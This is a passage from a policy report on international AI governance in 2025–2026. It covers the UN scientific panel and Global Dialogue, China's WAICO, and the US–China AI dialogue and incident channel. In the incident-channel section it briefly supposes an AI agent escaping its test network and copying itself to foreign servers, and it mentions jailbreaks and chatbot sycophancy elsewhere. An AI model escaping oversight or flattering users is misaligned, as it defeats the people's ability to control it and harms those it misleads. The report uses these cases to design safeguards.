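The American government is harder to connect with this work, since neither list of Singapore contributors names a US federal agency. American companies sent staff to both conferences, and some supplied information about how they manage AI agents. Tegmark thought the companies came because they could discuss their safety concerns without having to share their "secret sauce".

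Bengio and colleagues were disappointed with what developers had done. They wrote that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to prevent them, but that market incentives had not been enough to make companies act. They asked policymakers to require more openness from frontier developers, partly because researchers cannot study risks that companies do not disclose.

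## The UN dialogue and the World AI Cooperation Organization, 2025–2026

In July 2026 Yoshua Bengio presented another scientific report on AI, this one for the United Nations in Geneva. He co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which supplies evidence to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue is open to every member state and first met on 6 and 7 July. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which the Chinese government had proposed a year earlier. Supporters of both projects say they will give developing countries more influence over AI.

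### How the UN created its panel and dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, an annex to the broader Pact for the Future, UN member states promised to set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. The General Assembly set up both on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325. Assembly resolutions cannot oblige governments to regulate AI or companies to test their models.

Under the resolution, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, invited applications and proposed a list of names, and the Assembly made the appointments. No more than two members should share a nationality or an employer, so China and the United States should have at most four members between them, although most frontier developers are based in those two countries.

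The panel's task is to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a yearly report. The Assembly wanted the report to inform policy without telling governments what to do. It also limited the panel and the dialogue to non-military AI, which excludes autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear forces. The panel can study a criminal gang's use of an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, but not an army's use of the same model.

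Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. In the summary of its preliminary report, the panel promised to assess the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety, so it is much broader than the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads.

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarise the panel's main findings in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months, but reliable ways of controlling them were developing more slowly. The panel also documented links between severe mental health harms and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency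 to flatter its users and agree with them.

The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's work. Some researchers still doubted that the panel was independent. Virginia Dignum of Umeå University, who moderated a discussion at the Geneva dialogue, co-wrote an article published the next day arguing that the preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence.

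### Two days in Geneva

The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired the dialogue. All 193 member states had a seat, along with companies, campaigners and academics. One speaker said 170 countries were present.

Guterres opened the session by warning against letting the world "vibe-code" its future, a reference to writing software by telling an AI roughly what one wants. He proposed a child safety pledge, asked for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and wanted all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, which the dialogue had no mandate to discuss.

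The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Roberto Viola of the European Commission asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

Before the meeting, the organisers spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity building, which means helping countries acquire the people, equipment and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Most other groups ranked safety first. The difference is understandable, since many of these governments have no frontier developer to regulate and few people who could test a model. But it made it harder to get states to act on safety.

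### Incident reports and shared tests

The session on safe AI took place on the second day. According to the transcript, the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*, Costa Rica's Paula Bogantes Zamora, one of the two co-chairs, said "The world does not need more AI principles" and proposed a common way to prove that people were applying the existing ones.

She called her proposal "minimal viable interoperability". Before the next dialogue, countries would agree on shared terms and comparable categories of risk. They would document AI systems consistently, report incidents in compatible formats and test models in several languages. They would also start working towards mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's tests, audits and certificates.

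Suppose Costa Rica has tested a medical chatbot in Spanish and Kenya wants to use it too. If the two countries keep compatible records, Kenyan officials can see which version the Costa Ricans tested, for which dangers, and what they counted as a failure. The Kenyans could then focus on testing it in Kiswahili. For incident reports to be compatible, countries would first have to agree on what an incident is. Even within the United States, California and New York have had to coordinate their definitions.

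Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys explained why this is difficult. When Infosys tried to use AI to match requirements across different rulebooks, it found that "transparency" in an international standard meant that people could explain a model's behaviour, while in the EU's AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence. A company could therefore satisfy one rule and break another that used the same word. Ahmed thought that experts had to compare the individual controls behind each term and that a shared glossary would not be enough.

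Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, was more encouraging. Japan, working mainly with Singapore, had been comparing the G7's Hiroshima framework with one from Southeast Asia and had found far more similarities than gaps. However, both frameworks are voluntary, and binding laws may be harder to compare.

The other co-chair, Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and campaign groups, wanted AI companies to disclose more and independent testers to check what they disclosed. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, suggested linking national regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision before wide release. Regulators in two countries could then run a joint trial and share the evidence.

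The day after the dialogue, CAICT, the Chinese think tank that tests models, launched its own initiative at a neighbouring UN summit and asked organisations around the world to pool their testing abilities and benchmarks.

The Geneva session produced no recorded decision on incident reporting or testing. The dialogue's co-chairs said that practical work would matter more than new declarations. The second session is due in New York in May 2027, when the UN will also review the Global Digital Compact.

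Tanner and colleagues report that specialists who met privately on 23 July to discuss the summer's summits were broadly positive about Geneva. More than one saw it as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. They also noted that the Assembly had authorised only one more dialogue, although the panel has a three-year term. Costa Rica's plan therefore has less than a year to win support before the last scheduled meeting, which will take place under a new Secretary-General.

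### A network of centres for capacity building

Capacity building was the governments' first priority. On 5 July, the day before the dialogue, universities and AI centres had launched the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building at the World Trade Organization's headquarters in Geneva. Zong (2026) reports that the network had taken nearly two years to prepare, with UN support, and included nearly 30 centres and organisations in 19 countries.

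The African Union and institutions from Brazil, Cambodia, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Guinea, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Senegal and Vietnam signed the network's cooperation framework. The Chinese member is the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), which Fudan University in Shanghai had set up a year earlier with support from the city government. CGAIG developed the network with institutions from Senegal, India and other countries.

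CGAIG helped draft the operating rules, plan an interim secretariat and propose the first projects. It also worked on an "offer sheet", a list that would let a centre in Ethiopia, for example, find out whether one in India or Germany could train its staff. The members already have teachers, researchers and students, so they can begin before the network has a large central office. This gives the network a considerable advantage over a dialogue that must wait for diplomats to meet again.

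The evidence for the network's early work comes mainly from Fudan, which has an interest in presenting its part favourably. CGAIG's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026) reports that several members met again on 17 July at WAIC in Shanghai. Nobody has yet published figures for the people the network has trained. The network's purpose is closer to development than to safety, although officials who understand AI will be better able to judge a safety test.

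### From Li Qiang's proposal to a treaty

The Chinese government supported the UN's plans before the General Assembly approved them. At WAIC on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Geopolitechs (2025) translated into English. Its eleventh point backs a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue, and calls the UN the "primary channel" for digital governance.

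The plan has thirteen points. Most are about spreading AI, through data centres, open-source software, better data, cleaner energy and uses in farming or medicine. The tenth, on safety, recommends timely risk assessments, systems for testing AI, ways to share information about threats, and emergency responses. The twelfth, on capacity building, includes a suggestion that countries recognise each other's platforms for testing AI safety, an idea close to the one Costa Rica took to Geneva a year later.

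The United States had published its own AI plan two days before. The Americans wanted to lead in setting global standards, while the Chinese wanted the UN at the centre. But Li also proposed a new organisation outside the UN, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. Chinese officials called it a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*.

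President Xi Jinping promoted the proposed World AI Cooperation Organization at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea on 1 November 2025. Preparations were still under way the following June, when CGAIG's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) repeated an invitation for all parties to join. The founders signed the agreement a month later. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Guterres attended as a guest.

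Xi announced the new organisation the next day, at the opening of WAIC 2026. The premier had given the opening speech at the two previous conferences, so Xi's presence showed the importance the leadership now attached to the event. Representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended, along with 432 foreign speakers, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Sixth Tone reported that the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand also attended.

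In his speech Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. He also promised AI application centres run with regional bodies such as the African Union and the Arab League, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Ma and Zhang (2026) describe these measures in detail in *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*, written for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The training offer is useful but modest, at about a thousand places a year for the whole developing world.

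### Members, organs and money

*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* gives the fullest account of WAICO's founding agreement and lists the first 37 members. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, published it.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Joined soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (SESEC includes Russia here) | China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, Myanmar, Uzbekistan, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Cambodia, Tajikistan, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Oman | Vietnam, Iran, Brunei |
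| Africa | Ethiopia, South Africa, Kenya, Algeria, Mozambique, Cameroon, Zambia, Senegal, Congo (Brazzaville), Lesotho | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Most of the later members signed together on 31 July, as CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports. By November there were 38 founding members.

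WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai, and any state may join. Its Council of member states makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit other states or intergovernmental bodies as observers.

The founders had not settled the organisation's leadership when SESEC wrote. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, noted in the institute's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that little was known about its funding. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and has promised the training, so it will probably pay much of the early cost. A secretariat that depends on one government for money may find it hard to disappoint that government.

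China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, less than four months after the signing, making China the first member to do so. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still spoke of preparations and said China would help the organisation begin practical work, according to the news agency Xinhua. In late 2026, WAICO therefore had a signed agreement and members, but it was not yet operating and had no record to judge.

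### How much of WAICO is about safety

Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that WAICO's stated purpose is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". WAICO's other aims are mainly about development. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary by the RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, gives three objectives: wider international cooperation, better access to AI, and safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. It lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software.

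The organisation's priorities emphasise development even more. According to Xinhua's report of 19 July, the first is capacity building through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it. The third is to support the UN, and safety is not on the list. In November Guo again said that the focus would be practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

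Published summaries of the agreement do not mention testing frontier models, reporting serious incidents or setting red lines. The officials who briefed Xinhua also assured countries that membership would not bring "unnecessary" restrictions on their AI development. That assurance makes it easier for governments to join, but it also suggests WAICO is unlikely to stop a dangerous project. Even the 2025 Action Plan went further on safety, with a section on testing and emergency responses.

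In Shanghai, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control and called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that human control in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the internet regulator. Scientists who worry about loss of control are instead concerned with whether anyone could stop an AI system at all. A regulator with complete legal authority might still be unable to stop a model that had copied itself to servers abroad.

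WAICO could most plausibly improve safety through technical standards. Blablová cites studies finding that some leading Chinese models are easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. Those weaknesses spread as more countries adopt Chinese models, which are attractive because they are cheap and free to download. If WAICO's members asked for rigorous tests before adopting a model, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to improve. But members would have to choose to demand such tests, and many currently lack the staff to check the results.

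### A voice for developing countries

China and its partners present WAICO as a way to include countries that have been left out of AI governance. A November 2026 commentary in the Chinese newspaper Economic Daily argued that AI governance was fragmented and that developing countries were seriously under-represented in it. The facts support this complaint, as Bogantes told the Geneva meeting that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, had no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance.

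Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 AI initiative and said every nation needed a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan thought WAICO could become a leading international institution. Guterres's presence shows that the UN's leadership did not treat the organisation as an enemy, but it does not mean that the UN's members endorsed WAICO.

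The membership partly supports the claim to speak for developing countries. All but a few of the members are in Asia, Africa or Latin America. Some specialists at the July discussion dismissed WAICO as an "optics exercise" with few African participants, but ten of the 29 original signatories were African, and three more African states joined within weeks. But the list of 37 lacks several of the largest developing countries, including India, Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico. Thailand is also missing, though its prime minister attended the conference.

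The claim that WAICO complements the UN is harder to assess. Its founders pledged to uphold the UN Charter and support the Global Digital Compact. But Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) reports that WAICO operates outside the UN system, so the General Assembly cannot direct it. Its functions also overlap with existing work. The UN dialogue covers the AI divide, the capacity-building network trains people, and the UN's telecommunications agency helps write technical standards. WAICO could add money and projects to these efforts or draw attention and officials away from them.

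### A rival institution

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, sees WAICO as part of a Chinese effort to build parallel institutions under Beijing's leadership. He told CEIAS that China's idea of multilateralism rests on "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state should control its own digital affairs, and that it has little regard for international human rights law. He thinks WAICO can matter without replacing any existing body, because if it trains officials, coordinates research and sets standards, its members may come to regard Chinese practice as normal and defend it elsewhere.

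The agreement partly supports this argument, because its founders promised to respect national sovereignty and the chosen functions include standards. Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in India's World, likewise thinks China hopes to win support for a "state-centric" vision of technology. He adds that the United States has made this easier by retreating from international talks on AI and cyber rules.

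Blablová doubts that rules are the best place to look for China's influence. She thinks WAICO mostly gathers projects that China was already running with individual countries. It may bring Beijing a dependable group of supporters at the UN and more customers for Chinese AI. Chinese norms would then spread mainly through the models and equipment that countries adopt.

This strategy depends on China keeping its models open. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. Restrictions would take away much of what attracts poorer countries. Washington has also repeatedly changed its rules on foreign access to Anthropic's models, and Blablová thinks China may look like the more predictable partner.

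The charge that WAICO widens the divide with the United States has some force. India's World found no Western or strongly Western-aligned members and expected none to join. In the speech launching the organisation, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching" national security in AI, probably a criticism of American export controls. Washington set up its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and it had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Several of the specialists who met in July feared that the two groups together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two camps.

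The WAICO agreement allows any state to join and lets members cooperate with whomever they like, so countries do not have to choose a side. Kenya, for example, belongs to both WAICO and the international network of AI safety institutes, which does not include China. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

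## The United States–China AI dialogue and incident channel, 2026

In July 2026, days after China and its partners founded WAICO, news broke that the American and Chinese governments were planning to discuss AI. They held their first talks in New York on 20 September. Within a week they announced a continuing dialogue and an *incident channel*, an agreed line for one government to warn another of a serious AI incident.

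Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so a serious accident with a frontier model would probably begin in one of the two countries, and the developer's own government would be well placed to hear of it first. The wider forums give that government no quick way to tell the other government. The network of safety institutes does not include China, the United States is not a member of WAICO, and the UN dialogue meets for a few days a year.

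Scientists had already asked for something similar. The Venice signatories wanted national authorities to warn each other of AI emergencies, and the London signatories said Washington and Beijing had a particular responsibility for coordination. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each country sees the other as the problem, which makes that coordination difficult.

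### Beijing and New York

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit describes the two sides' shared aim as a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Trump and President Xi Jinping also agreed to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). These would be the first such talks since the single round in Geneva in 2024.

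The leaders did not immediately decide who would run the talks. Diplomats and technology officials had met in Geneva, but after the Beijing summit Reuters reported that the two countries' trade negotiators were now the main coordinators on AI issues.

Those negotiators met on 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American side, and Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang led the Chinese side. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of any AI incident serious enough to count as a national security event, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent described this as a way to communicate rather than anything like a treaty.

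The Americans may have wanted more. Earlier that month, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported that they planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. The governments did not mention such an exchange in their announcements on AI later that week.

Greer said the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed they had covered AI, but did not say whether China accepted the American proposal.

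On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry said follow-up work would continue under the same mechanism.

### One dialogue, two names

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on the second day Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too. The two governments then announced the dialogue and the channel. Both are compatible with Trump's remark, because neither restricts what a company may build.

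Each government published its own version, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
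| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" instead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese government's announcement kept the ordinary one. This could cause confusion, because researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a future system far more capable than people. Readers who saw only the American version might think the channel was for such systems and not for the models people use today.

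The other differences are small. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, so they apparently counted the New York talks as the first. Both also said they had agreed to create the channel, which means it was not yet working. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short bulletin from the Chinese state news agency, likewise announced a November round and an incident channel but gave no details of either.

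The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which CBS News reported as a separate item.

### Bessent's plans for November

Bessent gave the fullest account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they tested advanced models before release and kept people in charge of them.

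This agenda was wider than the one in New York. Better testing might prevent an accident, whereas a government would send an alert only after one had begun. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported the plan to share testing methods. Bessent did not suggest that either country would let the other test its models, so each would still have to trust the other's account of its results.

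On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The United States was preparing to discuss shared risks with China while making it harder for Chinese developers to build large models. American officials considered these aims compatible, but Chinese officials disagreed.

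### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the APEC summit of Asian and Pacific economies. It was their third meeting of the year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Afterwards, the participants gave different accounts of what they had agreed on AI.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. It also quotes Trump as saying the same day that he would not allow strong regulation to suppress the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his position with Xi's. Trump had moved a little since September, when he wanted no new guardrails, but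 he had not committed to any particular one.

Bessent's version was more specific. He told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 agreement in Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But in the same interview, Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at others only of "major" actions or operations. The first wording would cover a drone choosing its route, while the second might cover only the order to launch an attack.

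In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view. The only new agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account mentions neither guardrails nor military AI.

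The evidence for the military agreement is therefore weaker than the evidence for the Lima agreement, which both governments recorded in official summaries. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with what Bessent said, and the leaders may well have agreed on it in conversation. But without a shared text, Chinese and American generals cannot check what their leaders accepted.

It is unclear whether officials held a separate round of the AI dialogue in November. EconoTimes still described the talks as due on 17 November, and neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the published remarks by Trump and Bessent mention a session. The governments might have counted the leaders' conversation as the November exchange, since Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

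### How a warning would travel

The governments have published very little about how the channel will work, for example if an AI agent that an American company is testing breaks out of its test network and copies itself to rented servers, some in Shanghai.

Someone first has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. In New York, the Americans proposed a high threshold, under which an incident would have to be a national security event. The September announcements mention only "incidents", while Bessent later spoke of serious ones. A low threshold could bury important warnings among reports of routine failures. But if the threshold is high, the Americans might wait until the agent had damaged something in Shanghai, even though an earlier message would have let the Chinese shut down the servers.

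The threshold also has to cover cases where nobody is sure who is responsible. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) paraphrases Bessent as wanting each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents "involving its models". That works for a model running on its developer's own computers. But if criminals in a third country download a Chinese open-weight model and use it to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government may know less about the incident than the hospital does. The channel would be more useful if the victim's government could also use it to ask for help.

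A government can report only the accidents it knows about, and an agreement between the two governments does not by itself oblige any company to report its accidents. The company in the example would have to tell an American agency, which would have to understand the report and pass it on. The same would have to happen in China, where Asia Society found no single body with clear authority to evaluate frontier models.

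Neither government has named the office that will send and receive the messages. Bessent and He Lifeng can reach their presidents quickly, but they could not judge a technical warning without help. Specialists in cybersecurity or model testing would understand it sooner, though they might need permission to answer. Each country could appoint a technical duty officer who can call a named senior official at any hour. Both officers would need an interpreter and an agreed list of terms, since the governments do not use the same name for the technology.

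A useful first message could be short. It would describe what happened and when, which system was involved, whether it was still running, and what the other side should look for on its own networks. In the example, the addresses of the servers in Shanghai would matter far more than an explanation of how the agent was built. More detail might help Chinese defenders, but it could also reveal the company's secrets or show an attacker how to make another agent do the same.

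The sender should also state whether the incident was an accident. Chinese investigators who found an American AI agent on their servers might reasonably suspect an American intelligence agency, which is probably the sort of misunderstanding Bessent wanted to prevent. A prompt warning from Washington would make an accident more believable but would not prove it, because a government that had launched an attack could also call it an accident. The channel would work better if the sender offered evidence that the recipient could check, such as records of the agent's activity.

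The Chinese side would have to confirm that it had received the warning, then decide whether to shut down the servers, alert Chinese companies or ask for more information. The Americans would want to know whether Beijing might publish the warning or use it against the company. A government that expects to be punished for an honest report may not report the next accident. As the table shows, no public rule covers any of this.

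| Step | Settled in public | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A channel for AI incidents; "serious" ones, according to Bessent | The threshold, and whether it includes near misses and misuse by criminals |
| Sender and recipient | The two governments | The offices, their staff and their hours |
| Content | A prompt warning, according to Bessent | The details each side must give, and how to protect secrets |
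| Follow-up | Nothing | Any duty to reply, help or keep the message confidential |

The words attributed to Bessent describe American expectations. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) also attributes the plan for rapid warnings to him. The Chinese announcements mention neither speed nor seriousness.

### Safety talks inside a trade negotiation

Specialists who welcome the channel see it as a beginning. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) discussed the plan for the American Institute for Security and Technology in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. The title gives the best reason to start before the details are ready, since officials who have never spoken will find it hard to trust each other in an emergency. Analysts cited by CBS News saw no breakthrough in Washington but thought the new working groups could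 stop disputes from escalating.

In China, Fudan University (2026) published an assessment ten days after the Beijing summit that called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. A commentary from Fudan University also said that using trade negotiators was practical because they already met often and had a fairly stable channel. The New York talks were part of the eighth round of trade consultations, which supports this point.

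The same commentary predicted that trade officials would pull the AI talks towards trade, particularly export controls and the governance of models. It was wrong about export controls, at least in New York, where the Americans refused to discuss them. That refusal kept the safety talks from becoming a negotiation over chips but, as in 2024, it also excluded the subject on which China most wanted progress.

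Other Chinese commentators, along with state media, distrusted the talks. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that they thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai. They expected more American restrictions whatever happened in the talks, and the November chip rules confirmed that expectation. On the American side, Bessent said in the interview about the military agreement that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks.

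These suspicions make it risky to link the AI talks to trade. If a tariff dispute stops the trade negotiators from meeting, the AI talks may stop too. Either side could also withhold cooperation on safety to win concessions on tariffs, chips or rare earths, the metals whose export China restricts. After the May summit, specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* discussed the "uncertain promise" of the new channels between the two governments.

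Events in November are some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this worry. The leaders still discussed AI three days after the new chip restrictions, and Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the agreement on military decisions. But this was a mild test, because both presidents wanted a friendly summit and neither had to share anything sensitive. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected harder tests from the chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington.

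Separating the talks from the trade negotiations would not guarantee their survival either. The Geneva dialogue was separate, and it still ended when Biden left office. The present arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

The incident channel could be less fragile than the dialogue, because technical staff could keep answering messages even if ministers stopped meeting. Before that can happen, the two governments must name the staff and agree on what they should report. For now, trade negotiators are responsible for that work, and their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027 unless the leaders extend it.

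## How the forums compare and which effects have lasted

Eight forums account for most of the international discussion of frontier AI risk between 2023 and the end of 2026.

| Forum | Track | Convenor | Members | Both Americans and Chinese? | Main output | Permanent staff | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Bund Dialogue | 2, with room for officials | Seven Chinese lead founders | 29 Chinese institutions | No, only Chinese | A charter | None known | No session on record |
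| IDAIS | Mostly 2 | Four scientists, with the Safe AI Forum | Invited experts, roughly 20 to 30 signatories a meeting | Yes | Five consensus statements | Yes, at the Safe AI Forum | Four more meetings after the first, and workshops |
| AI summits | 1, with companies | The host government | 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley; 92 signatories in New Delhi | Yes, but China signed no government text in Seoul and the US refused to sign in Paris | Declarations, company commitments, a scientific report | None known | Switzerland in 2027 |
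| Network of safety institutes | 1 | Member governments; Britain coordinates | Nine countries and the EU | No, China is not a member | Joint tests and guidance | The institutes' own | Work on testing agents |
| Singapore conferences | 1.5 | Singapore's government | More than 100 participants from 13 countries in 2026 | Yes | A list of research priorities | Singapore's officials | A second edition in 2026 |
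| UN dialogue | 1, open to others | UN General Assembly | 193 states | Yes | Discussion, with no recorded decision on tests or incidents | UN officials | New York in May 2027 |
| WAICO | 1 | China | 38 founding members | No, the US is not a member | A founding agreement | Secretariat planned | China has ratified; not yet operating |
| US–China dialogue | 1 | Both governments' trade negotiators | Two governments | Yes | An agreement to create an incident channel | None named | No confirmed round in November |

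### Two rivals, few institutions

Forums that include both Americans and Chinese have mostly produced texts. The institutes' network runs joint tests but has no Chinese member, and WAICO will have a council and a secretariat but no American member. Rival governments can agree on a declaration in a few days, but to run a standing body together they would have to keep agreeing on who pays, who leads it and who may examine whose models. IDAIS avoids this problem because a private non-profit employs its staff, so neither government has to approve the budget. The UN already had staff and meeting rooms, but the General Assembly has authorised only one more session of its dialogue.

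Forums with staff have also been more likely to meet again. Fudan University names Fynn Heide as executive director of the Safe AI Forum, so IDAIS has someone to arrange the next meeting. Promises by officials have been less reliable. In late August 2024, Jake Sullivan and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed to hold a second round of the Geneva talks "at an appropriate time", according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. It did not take place before Biden left office. The 2026 dialogue has no named staff either. A caption in Gilad Abiri's 24 November commentary in Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, still described the next round as due that month.

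Staff may not be the whole explanation, since a convenor who pays for an office was probably committed to a series from the start.

The forums are also less independent of each other than the table suggests. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists all four IDAIS founders among the 14 people who steered the second Singapore text. Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, who lead institutions that helped found the West Bund Dialogue, were on the same committee. Yoshua Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel.

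This overlap makes it hard to tell what any one forum caused, because the same person may take an idea to several meetings. Evidence for an effect includes the forum having come first, the same people having taken part in both, later text that borrows the forum's wording, and officials acknowledging the connection. An effect is well supported if several of these kinds of evidence agree and no other explanation fits as well. It is plausible if the evidence fits but another explanation fits equally well, and unsupported if little more than the order of events connects it to the forum.

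### Bletchley and the safety institutes

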